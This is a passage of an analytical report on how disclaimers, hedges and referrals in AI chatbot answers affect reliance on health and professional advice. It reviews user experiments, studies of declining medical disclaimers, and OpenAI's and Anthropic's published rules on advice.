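Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that about 14 million US adults say they have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Unless nearly all of those who skipped a visit belong to that 4%, some of them acted on information they did not fully trust. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes would only repeat what these people already believe.

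West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* comes closer to measuring influence than the question in the British trial, because its wording about providers people "otherwise would have seen" excludes anyone who had no intention of going. It still depends on people knowing why they stayed at home, and it does not distinguish a cold that cleared up from an illness that got worse. It also misses anyone who became too ill to answer.

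## Experiments that change the disclaimer or the hedge

The AI Security Institute's trial could not show what a warning does. To test that, researchers have to put different wording around the same advice and compare how people respond. Several teams have done this since 2023, usually with a few hundred adults recruited online. They have mostly found that it is easy to make people rely on a chatbot less, but hard to limit that effect to cases where the chatbot is wrong.

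### Measuring reliance

For numerical answers, the usual measure is weight of advice. It is the distance someone moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 400 jellybeans. A chatbot suggests 800, and she settles on 600. She has moved 200 out of a possible 400, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first guess and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's.

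Weight of advice is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, give the example of a person who guesses 600, receives advice of 544 and then answers 4,480. Her weight of advice is −69.3, which is a poor measure of how much she trusted the chatbot. The researchers excluded values below −5 or above 5.

Weight of advice also does not show whether the woman was right to change her guess. Going from 400 to 600 improves her guess if the jar holds 856 jellybeans but worsens it if the jar holds 403. Her weight of advice is 0.5 either way, so researchers also have to compare her answers with the correct number. They look only at cases where her first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise they cannot tell whether she followed it.

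| | The advice would have improved her answer | The advice would not have improved it |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| She keeps her own answer | Under-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The two columns show how often people follow helpful advice and how often they follow unhelpful advice. Someone who always follows the chatbot's advice scores 100% on both, and someone who always ignores it scores 0%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a ratio of appropriate reliance. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they cannot tell the two apart. A useful warning would lower the second score without lowering the first.

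### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues used these measures to compare three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 American adults and kept 397 after attention checks. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). Participants answered alone, read the advice and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers had prepared good and bad versions of the advice beforehand and chose at random which one each person saw.

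The control group saw a recommendation with an explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers used red or pink to highlight the words that the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group read reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

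The LSAT results were:

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62* |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38%* | 1.35 |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37%* | 1.54 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group. People who saw highlighted words or had to work out the answer followed wrong advice less often, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often. Only the disclaimer moved both figures in the desired direction. Neither change was significant on its own, but the ratio was (p = 0.04).

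The disclaimer did not do this for the jars. People counted as following advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the disclaimer group followed 74% of the helpful advice and 53% of the unhelpful advice, compared with 80% and 61% in the control group. Neither difference was significant, and the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed barely changed. The disclaimer did significantly reduce the average weight of advice, so people moved less towards both helpful and unhelpful suggestions.

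Withholding the answer had the same drawback, but worse. It reduced how often people followed unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, and helpful advice from 91% to 67%, counting any movement towards the advice as following it. Many people apparently preferred their own guess to doing the final calculation.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the longer advice in the jar task may explain the different results. Another possible explanation is that the disclaimer asked people to verify the answer, and they could do so only in the LSAT task. They could check a logical argument using what was on the page, but they could not count beans hidden behind other beans, and the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. If that is the reason, the LSAT result is weak evidence about medicine, because the 74-year-old woman with the new blood-pressure tablet cannot work out by reasoning alone whether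 it is dangerous to stop taking it.

The LSAT result also needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. The researchers compared each of the three versions with the control on three scores, once for the LSAT and at three thresholds for the jars. With 36 comparisons, a single result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence. The disclaimer group's final answers were also not significantly more accurate than the control group's. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen the better of their own answer and the chatbot's.

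The conditions also made the disclaimer more likely to work. It was new to participants and appeared directly under each answer, and participants had already thought about the question. Chatbot users, by contrast, often ask a question before thinking about it, and the company's notice usually sits at the edge of the screen.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The review is right that the more laborious versions reduced reliance without helping people distinguish good advice from bad. But the disclaimer itself does not fit the claim about awareness and behaviour well. People who saw it gave the advice less weight, although they did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate. Highlighting fits better, since it lowered people's opinion of the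 advice on every question the researchers asked and had the least effect on what they did.

On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. But among people who followed wrong advice, confidence rose less in the disclaimer group.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge can single out doubtful answers, whereas a disclaimer applies equally to all of them. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early test of hedges in medicine, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no health questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. All participants could also search the internet.

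For two of the groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
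| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the personal hedges made a significant difference. They brought people's accuracy almost up to that of the group without any AI. (That group did not see the AI's answers, so its agreement figure shows how often people would have reached the same conclusion anyway.)

Random hedges helped, even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, because they made people look elsewhere. In the group with personal hedges, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. A search could correct a wrong answer and would usually confirm a right one.

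People still often relied too much on the AI when it hedged. When it gave a wrong answer with a personal hedge, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 44% when it gave a wrong answer without one. The group without AI got 65% of the same questions right.

The AI in the study was wrong 50% of the time, which also favors any wording that makes people doubt it. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that a personal hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. On those figures, personal hedges added at random improve accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 points on right ones, so their threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, and they give every mistake equal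 weight, although some medical mistakes are more serious than others. But a model that is usually right could easily do harm by hedging indiscriminately.

The strength of a hedge matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it came with different phrases:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's..." | 4% |
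| "I'm pretty sure it's..." | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's..." | 68% |
| "I am certain it's..." | 96% |

"Fairly sure" persuaded many more people than "pretty sure", a difference few speakers would expect. The weakest phrases worked almost like a refusal, yet "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt from the chat models in the study. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a personal hedge. Those answers also gave an explanation and links, and the questions were too hard for most people to answer unaided. A developer therefore can't assume that a phrase will always have the same effect.

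### What a model knows and what readers infer

Random hedges are useful in an experiment, but a real chatbot should hedge when it is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Then they showed people the model's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and the reader gives it 95%.

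The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers also compared pairs of right and wrong answers to test how well people could tell them apart. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, but readers' confidence was higher for the right answer in only 59% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Internal confidence was therefore a useful sign of which answers were wrong, but most of that information did not reach readers.

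Readers trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model is. Developers train models on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also generate whatever text best supports it.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant saw consistently well-matched hedges, so this result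 only simulates the effect of a system that produces them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which answer is right. People agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39% of those same cases.

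Hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study but not in Steyvers's, partly because Kim's participants could look things up, while Steyvers's had only the model's explanation and their own knowledge. If the chatbot tells the woman it is unsure whether she can safely stop taking her tablet, she needs somewhere else to ask. In medicine, a hedge will often be of little use without a caveat she can check or a referral she can use.

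### Later work on hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared a model's own hedges with hedges that the researchers placed on exactly those turns where the AI was wrong. With the researchers' hedges, people's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the right ones hardly changed. The researchers could produce this result only because they already knew the answers.

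They also had the model hedge selectively, based on a measure of its own uncertainty. Of the 42 turns it hedged, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Hedging lowered acceptance from 87% to 49% on the right ones and from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of unhedged mistakes rose from 56% to 62%. People may treat an answer without a hedge as safe once they have seen the AI hedge others, but a rise this small could be chance.

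*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how much text each sign of uncertainty covered. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, by contrast, highlighting words reduced reliance on wrong advice. Marking the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. An intermediate version, which marked relations within the answer, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have used the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

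*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models often don't produce suitable hedges in the first place. In a 2023 study, models asked how confident they were in their explanations gave figures averaging 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. A 2025 study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a patient may most need an explanation. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test this.

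People can learn to correct for an overconfident model. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) initially assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. Over 50 trials, most groups learned how the AI's reported confidence related to its accuracy, even when it was consistently overconfident or underconfident.

Chatbot users may not get that chance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they found out the correct answers. When they didn't, the assistant's earlier helpfulness had no apparent effect on their behaviour in the final trials. The paper cites two older studies that did find learning without feedback, so the question is open. But someone who follows advice about dizziness and recovers may never learn whether the advice was right, and is unlikely to ask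 50 similar questions.

### Why a standing warning may fail

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" may be too general to act on. The best evidence comes from Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They showed 500 American adults the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. One group saw only the usual notice below the conversations. The other four groups first read cards that each described a risk and illustrated it with a flawed answer about health. Some cards covered the risks of language models in general, and others covered the risks of using them for health. Two of these four groups also learned why models make such mistakes.

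The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. The health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining why models make mistakes had no clear additional effect. People who had read the cards were also less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but everyone still preferred the chatbot for companionship.

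Zhou and colleagues had hoped that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.97 with the usual notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how, so even a detailed warning can leave people without specific steps to take.

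That is moderately good evidence, but every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment cannot show how the usual notice compares with none. It also measured how confident people were, not whether they chose well. Among those who saw only the usual notice, the people who knew least about language models were the most confident, so a loss of confidence in that group might be an improvement.

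The content of advice also affects people, whatever its label. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible. But whether the advice sounded intuitive mattered about as much, and it mattered more when the patient had chest pain than when he wanted to lower his cholesterol. The counterintuitive advice was accurate, so the people who doubted it relied on it too little. The study did not test a disclaimer, but a general one would not correct that mistake and might reinforce it.

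Disclaimers may also fail because of habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, especially if nothing bad follows. The evidence for this is strong in computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and found that they heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance.

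It is reasonable to expect people to pay less attention to a chatbot disclaimer the more often they see it, but these experiments did not test this. Zhou and colleagues showed people the cards once, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. That would make it more like a hedge, which also depends on the model identifying when it is likely to be wrong.

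A third explanation is that people take the warning as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. The evidence for this is weak because it consists of a few free-text comments. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts on finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, in bold at the end, or in ordinary type at the end, or with no disclaimer. One respondent wrote that they trusted a text more because its disclaimer suggested that the AI knew its own limits.

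Todkar's results are inconclusive. The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 for no disclaimer. People who saw no disclaimer should have reported no influence, so the question evidently did not measure what it was meant to. Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness" in the texts on AI, because a disclaimer at the top scored lowest, but it scored only 0.01 points below no disclaimer.

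Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought the AI hedged because it could not answer the question properly, which is how a developer would want them to read the hedge. A small number thought it was trying to seem thoughtful or protect its credibility, and some thought it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility". Some Australians similarly told ASIC's researchers that companies use disclaimers to protect themselves. On the evidence so far, people seem at least as likely to dismiss a warning as legal cover as they are to admire its candour.

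### When disclosure makes the adviser worse

All these explanations concern the person who reads the warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can also affect the person who gives the advice. Their participants estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. In one version, the estimators learned that their adviser profited from a high estimate.

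The advisers with this conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Those estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra bias. They ended up worse off than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount his suggestion may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel freer to exaggerate because he thinks the disclosure has given them fair warning.

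The result applies most directly to payment. If a developer earned a commission on the bond fund its chatbot recommended to the 58-year-old man, honesty would require telling him, but the experiment suggests he would not discount the recommendation enough. The result also weakens the case for requiring British firms to explain how they fund targeted support, at least if that explanation is customers' only protection.

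The experiment with advisers applies less directly to a notice that an answer may be wrong, because such a notice discloses fallibility, not a motive to mislead. A line below the chat box is usually not part of the model's input, so adding one does not change the answer. But the developer might behave like the advisers. A company that believes its notice has warned users may let its model answer more boldly, or spend less on finding mistakes. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, because in every one the researchers decided what the AI would say before anyone saw the warning.

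## How developers dropped the medical disclaimer and rewrote their rules on advice

In those experiments, the researchers decided where a disclaimer appeared. In ordinary use, the company puts a standing notice on the screen, and the model may also include a sentence such as "I am not a doctor" in its answer. ChatGPT still has its notice, but by early 2025 the newest models from several developers had almost stopped including such sentences. Around the same time, OpenAI revised its rules for users and models on professional advice.

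### From 26.3% to 0.97%

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the decline in medical disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Between February and April 2025, they put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released since 2022. The questions came from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions to models that can interpret images. The prompts were simple, such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Because a model's answers vary, the researchers submitted everything three times.

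They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The years in the table are the models' release years.

| Released | Average share of text answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
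| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, among others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The decline was less smooth than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and the 2024 average would be far lower without Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the decline is clear even within one company. The disclaimer rate for OpenAI's models fell from 26.3% to 16.5%, then to 14.7%, and reached zero with GPT-4.5.

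For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit its other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still wrote a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%, so disclaimers on images seem to have roughly halved rather than disappeared. They did disappear quickly at OpenAI, where the May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote one for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7% and the November version for none.

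Such a large change within six months, between versions of the same model, suggests that something in OpenAI's training changed. OpenAI may not have meant to remove the disclaimer, since people who rate answers during training may prefer those without one. Sharma and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell which design changes were responsible.

### Which questions got a disclaimer

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that wrote the most disclaimers in 2022 and 2023, added one to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, compared with 13.7% of those about emergencies and 80.7% of those about mental health. If the 74-year-old woman had asked it whether to stop taking her new blood-pressure tablet, she would almost certainly not have seen a disclaimer. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 12.6% for mental health, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication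 safety.

The models did better with images, where they wrote more disclaimers for serious findings than for normal ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, and in 52% of its answers about those in the most suspicious category.

Sharma and colleagues also found that models that interpreted images more accurately wrote fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They consider this a safety concern, because users may overestimate a model that is accurate but still no substitute for a doctor. However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to write fewer disclaimers, so the correlation may only reflect when the models were released. The correlation is also across models, and the study did not test whether any single model dropped the disclaimer only when its answer was right. If one did, users could have treated a disclaimer as a sign that the answer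 might be wrong.

### What the figure leaves out

The researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it does not describe the model's limits. Under their definition, an answer that reads "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now" has no disclaimer. They also did not count hedges or caveats. They reached the models through programming interfaces, which do not show the on-screen notice that ChatGPT users see. The 0.97% therefore does not mean that 99% of answers lacked safety advice.

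A second study gives a very different picture because it counted referrals. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis and colleagues, 2026) used 227 real questions that patients had sent to doctors online. A doctor and a psychologist classed 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025 the researchers put all of them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, which produced 908 answers. They graded each answer by the strongest safety advice in it:

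1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see a doctor urgently

About 97% of the answers contained some kind of referral, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. At least 88% of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Grok were in the top two grades, compared with 74% of DeepSeek's.

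Both studies tested Grok 3. It wrote no disclaimers in the first, but in the second it told people to see a doctor, urgently or otherwise, 89% of the time. The definitions explain much of the gap, but the questions differed too. Sharma and colleagues used short search queries. Reis and colleagues used patients' own accounts of undiagnosed symptoms and excluded anyone who had already seen a doctor in person about the problem. The remaining patients are the ones a chatbot is most likely to refer, so the 97% is probably higher than the rate for medical questions in general.

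GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. Two doctors checked 240 answers, and GPT-4o's agreement with the doctors was moderate to substantial, though usually lower than their agreement with each other.

### Whether the referrals fitted the cases

All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. All but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions told the patient outright to see a doctor. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers had a worse record, appearing six times as often for mental health as for emergencies.

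The models were not as good at telling patients how quickly to seek care. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them to low-urgency patients, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get one. Some of those patients may not have needed one, since the researchers' "high" category included cases that called for a timely visit rather than an immediate one. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, gave 87 urgent referrals, more than twice the number of high-urgency patients.

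GPT-4o, Claude and Grok also referred most low-urgency patients to a doctor, although the raters had judged that online advice would be enough at first. A referral that appears in nearly every answer starts to resemble a disclaimer, because the user learns little from it about her own case. Following it can also cost her money or take an appointment that someone else needs.

The researchers also did not check whether the medical advice was correct. They asked each question in a new conversation, so the study could not detect what Scott Winters alleges, that ChatGPT's referrals faded over months of use.

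### The warning on Google's AI Overviews

The placement of a standing notice matters as well as its wording. Google has said that AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above its search results, tell people "when it's important to seek out expert advice" or to verify the information. But *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's 2026 report for the Guardian, found no such disclaimer when users first see medical advice. Someone who reads only the first few lines would miss any warning further on.

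Google's statement describes advising people to see an expert when it is important, which would be more useful than putting the same disclaimer under every summary if the model can identify the important cases. That is difficult in a search engine because people type a few words and may leave out their age or other medicines. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who worked on the study in which people trusted inaccurate medical answers, made a similar point to Gregory about missing context. He thinks disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to engage more critically.

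The experiments on disclaimers only partly support that claim. Even a prominent notice may have little effect, like the red lettering in *Smith v Eric S Bush*.

### OpenAI's usage policy and the false report

From 29 October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited customers from using its products to give people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The policy gave law and medicine as examples.

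Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. The betting platform Kalshi said so in a post it later deleted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* repeated a claim by the media outlet NEXTA that the chatbot was now an "educational tool" and not a consultant. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated, but that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour.

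The clause was not very new. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October, four weeks before the clause took effect, already contains it. Techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor* notes that the previous policy also barred people from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that the main change was the reference to a licence.

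In their lawsuits, Nippon Life and Winters's lawyers both date OpenAI's restriction to October 2025. The earlier ban weakens Nippon's account. Winters's lawyers have a better argument, because the old rule covered people who *provide* advice, and a man asking about his own dizziness is not obviously providing any.

The lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government mostly saw the clause as an attempt to move responsibility to users. Brenda Leong of ZwillGen said that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT for such things at their own risk. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought that OpenAI might even countersue users for breaking its terms if they accused it of malpractice. He expected the clause to hurt people who represent themselves, since they would keep asking for legal advice anyway. Anthony Davis of FisherBroyles said that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give advice,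 which the clause makes harder to establish. The contract requirement is too simple as a general rule, since *Hedley Byrne* allowed for a duty of care without a contract.

OpenAI has since changed the wording in users' favour. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice that needs a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her own tablet or her own eviction is not offering a tool to others, so she no longer appears to break the rule. This would weaken a countersuit of the kind Roberts described, at least over conversations after the change. OpenAI does not include this change in its published list of changes.

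The same clause now bars customers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. It is a title rule, like the amended S7263 in New York, but OpenAI enforces it by contract. A company that built a character such as "Emilie" on an OpenAI model would risk losing access to the model.

### The rule for the model

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and which it uses in training. The first version, *Model Spec* (2024), said that on legal, medical and financial topics the model should provide information "without providing regulated advice". The model should keep any disclaimer concise, explain that it could not give regulated advice, and recommend a professional where appropriate.

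The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) replaced "regulated advice" with "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", though the old phrase still appears in the heading. To follow the new wording, the model only has to leave some room for doubt, and doesn't need to know which advice the law regulates in the user's country.

Hedging an answer does not necessarily make it legal. If the chatbot tells the 58-year-old man that a named bond fund "would probably suit" someone with his plans, the advice is not definitive, but in Australia it could still be personal advice.

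OpenAI made its rule on disclaimers stricter in the same revision, in February 2025. It had said that any disclaimer should be short, and now said that the model should include one, stating that it is not a professional "and/or" recommending qualified help when appropriate. Soon afterward, Sharma and colleagues began testing GPT-4.5 and found that it never wrote a disclaimer. The rule leaves some room for that result, because "and/or" lets a referral take the disclaimer's place. OpenAI kept the same text in the October 2025 edition, where it also says that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

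In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The answer OpenAI recommends begins by declining to give "direct financial advice", then says that broad index funds serve most people better than individual shares and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. The answer OpenAI marks as wrong includes a clear disclaimer that the model is not a licensed adviser, but adds only that the choice depends on the user's goals, which gives the user almost no help in deciding.

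In the other example, a user gets dizzy on standing up quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer says the usual cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, which can result from dehydration or certain medications. It suggests standing up slowly and explains when to see a doctor. It doesn't say "I am not a doctor", so Sharma and colleagues would have recorded it as having no disclaimer. The answer marked as wrong only gives a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

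OpenAI also counts it as a violation to answer a user who says he might kill himself with a reply that begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", even though the reply goes on to give a crisis line. The approved reply responds to his distress first. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote far more disclaimers on mental health than on any other subject, so their decline may have improved some conversations.

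The summaries of later updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule on professional advice, but they do show OpenAI moving its models toward fewer caveats. In March 2026, it said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. OpenAI did not say whether "caveats" meant routine disclaimers or specific conditions, such as a warning about stopping beta-blockers suddenly. Users would lose much less if it removed only the routine disclaimers.

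### Terms of use and training compared

| | OpenAI's usage policy (November 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Users and companies that build on the models | The model |
| Professional advice | No tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved | Information, but not definitive advice |
| Disclaimer | None required | A short disclaimer, a referral or both |

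The false report came from reading the usage policy as if it were the Model Spec. The two documents can also set different requirements for similar advice. A start-up that builds a legal chatbot on OpenAI's model must involve a lawyer before the chatbot gives tenants tailored advice, while ChatGPT itself can discuss the same tenant's case in detail as long as it does not sound definitive. Companies that build on the model can instruct it to set aside the Spec's rule on professional advice, which leaves the usage policy as OpenAI's main limit on them.

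Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, which is close to what regulators call personal advice, and it treats needless caveats as excessive caution. Yet Anthropic, like Google, protects itself with disclaimers about legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government. A user may therefore get a direct recommendation from a model while its developer disclaims responsibility for that recommendation elsewhere.

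### Whether users lost a safeguard

Sharma and colleagues think that users did, and want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Rotella's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* proposes a prominent notice before any conversation begins, and suggests that Congress could make it a condition of legal protection for developers. Texas set a similar condition for software publishers in 1999. Such a notice is easy to add and does not stop anyone from getting an answer. In one of the experiments on disclaimers, a reminder directly under the answer seemed to help people reject bad advice on logic questions.

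The other view is that the developers dropped a disclaimer that did little. Even in 2022, most answers lacked it, including almost all of those about medicines, where a mistake can be dangerous. Its wording was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Models still included advice to see a doctor, which people can act on.

The second view fits the evidence better for the sentence "I am not a doctor", but it is less convincing as a defence of everything that developers have removed. Neither study tracked referrals, hedges or specific caveats across model generations, so these may have declined too. If developers train models to please users who dislike interruptions, useful warnings could disappear along with the useless ones. Reis and colleagues call for studies that follow the same measures over time.

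Developers also had less reason to keep the disclaimer in answers, where it annoys users, than in the terms, which hardly anyone reads until there is a lawsuit. OpenAI cited its terms in response to both Nippon Life and Winters, but Winters says he was relying on the answers.

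## How a model should choose between a plain answer, a hedge, a caveat and a refusal

In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to inform people without giving definitive advice, while in its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give frank advice that fits the person. Both documents leave the model to judge how much doubt to express about an answer and when to withhold it. That judgment depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how the wording affects who follows the answer.

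### A simple decision model

Let q be the probability that an answer is wrong. Someone who acts on a right answer gains a benefit B, and someone who acts on a wrong one suffers a harm H. Both are measured against not acting, which counts as zero. Let r be the share of users who act on the answer when it is right, and w the share who act on it when it is wrong. The average value of the reply is:

value = (1 − q) × r × B − q × w × H

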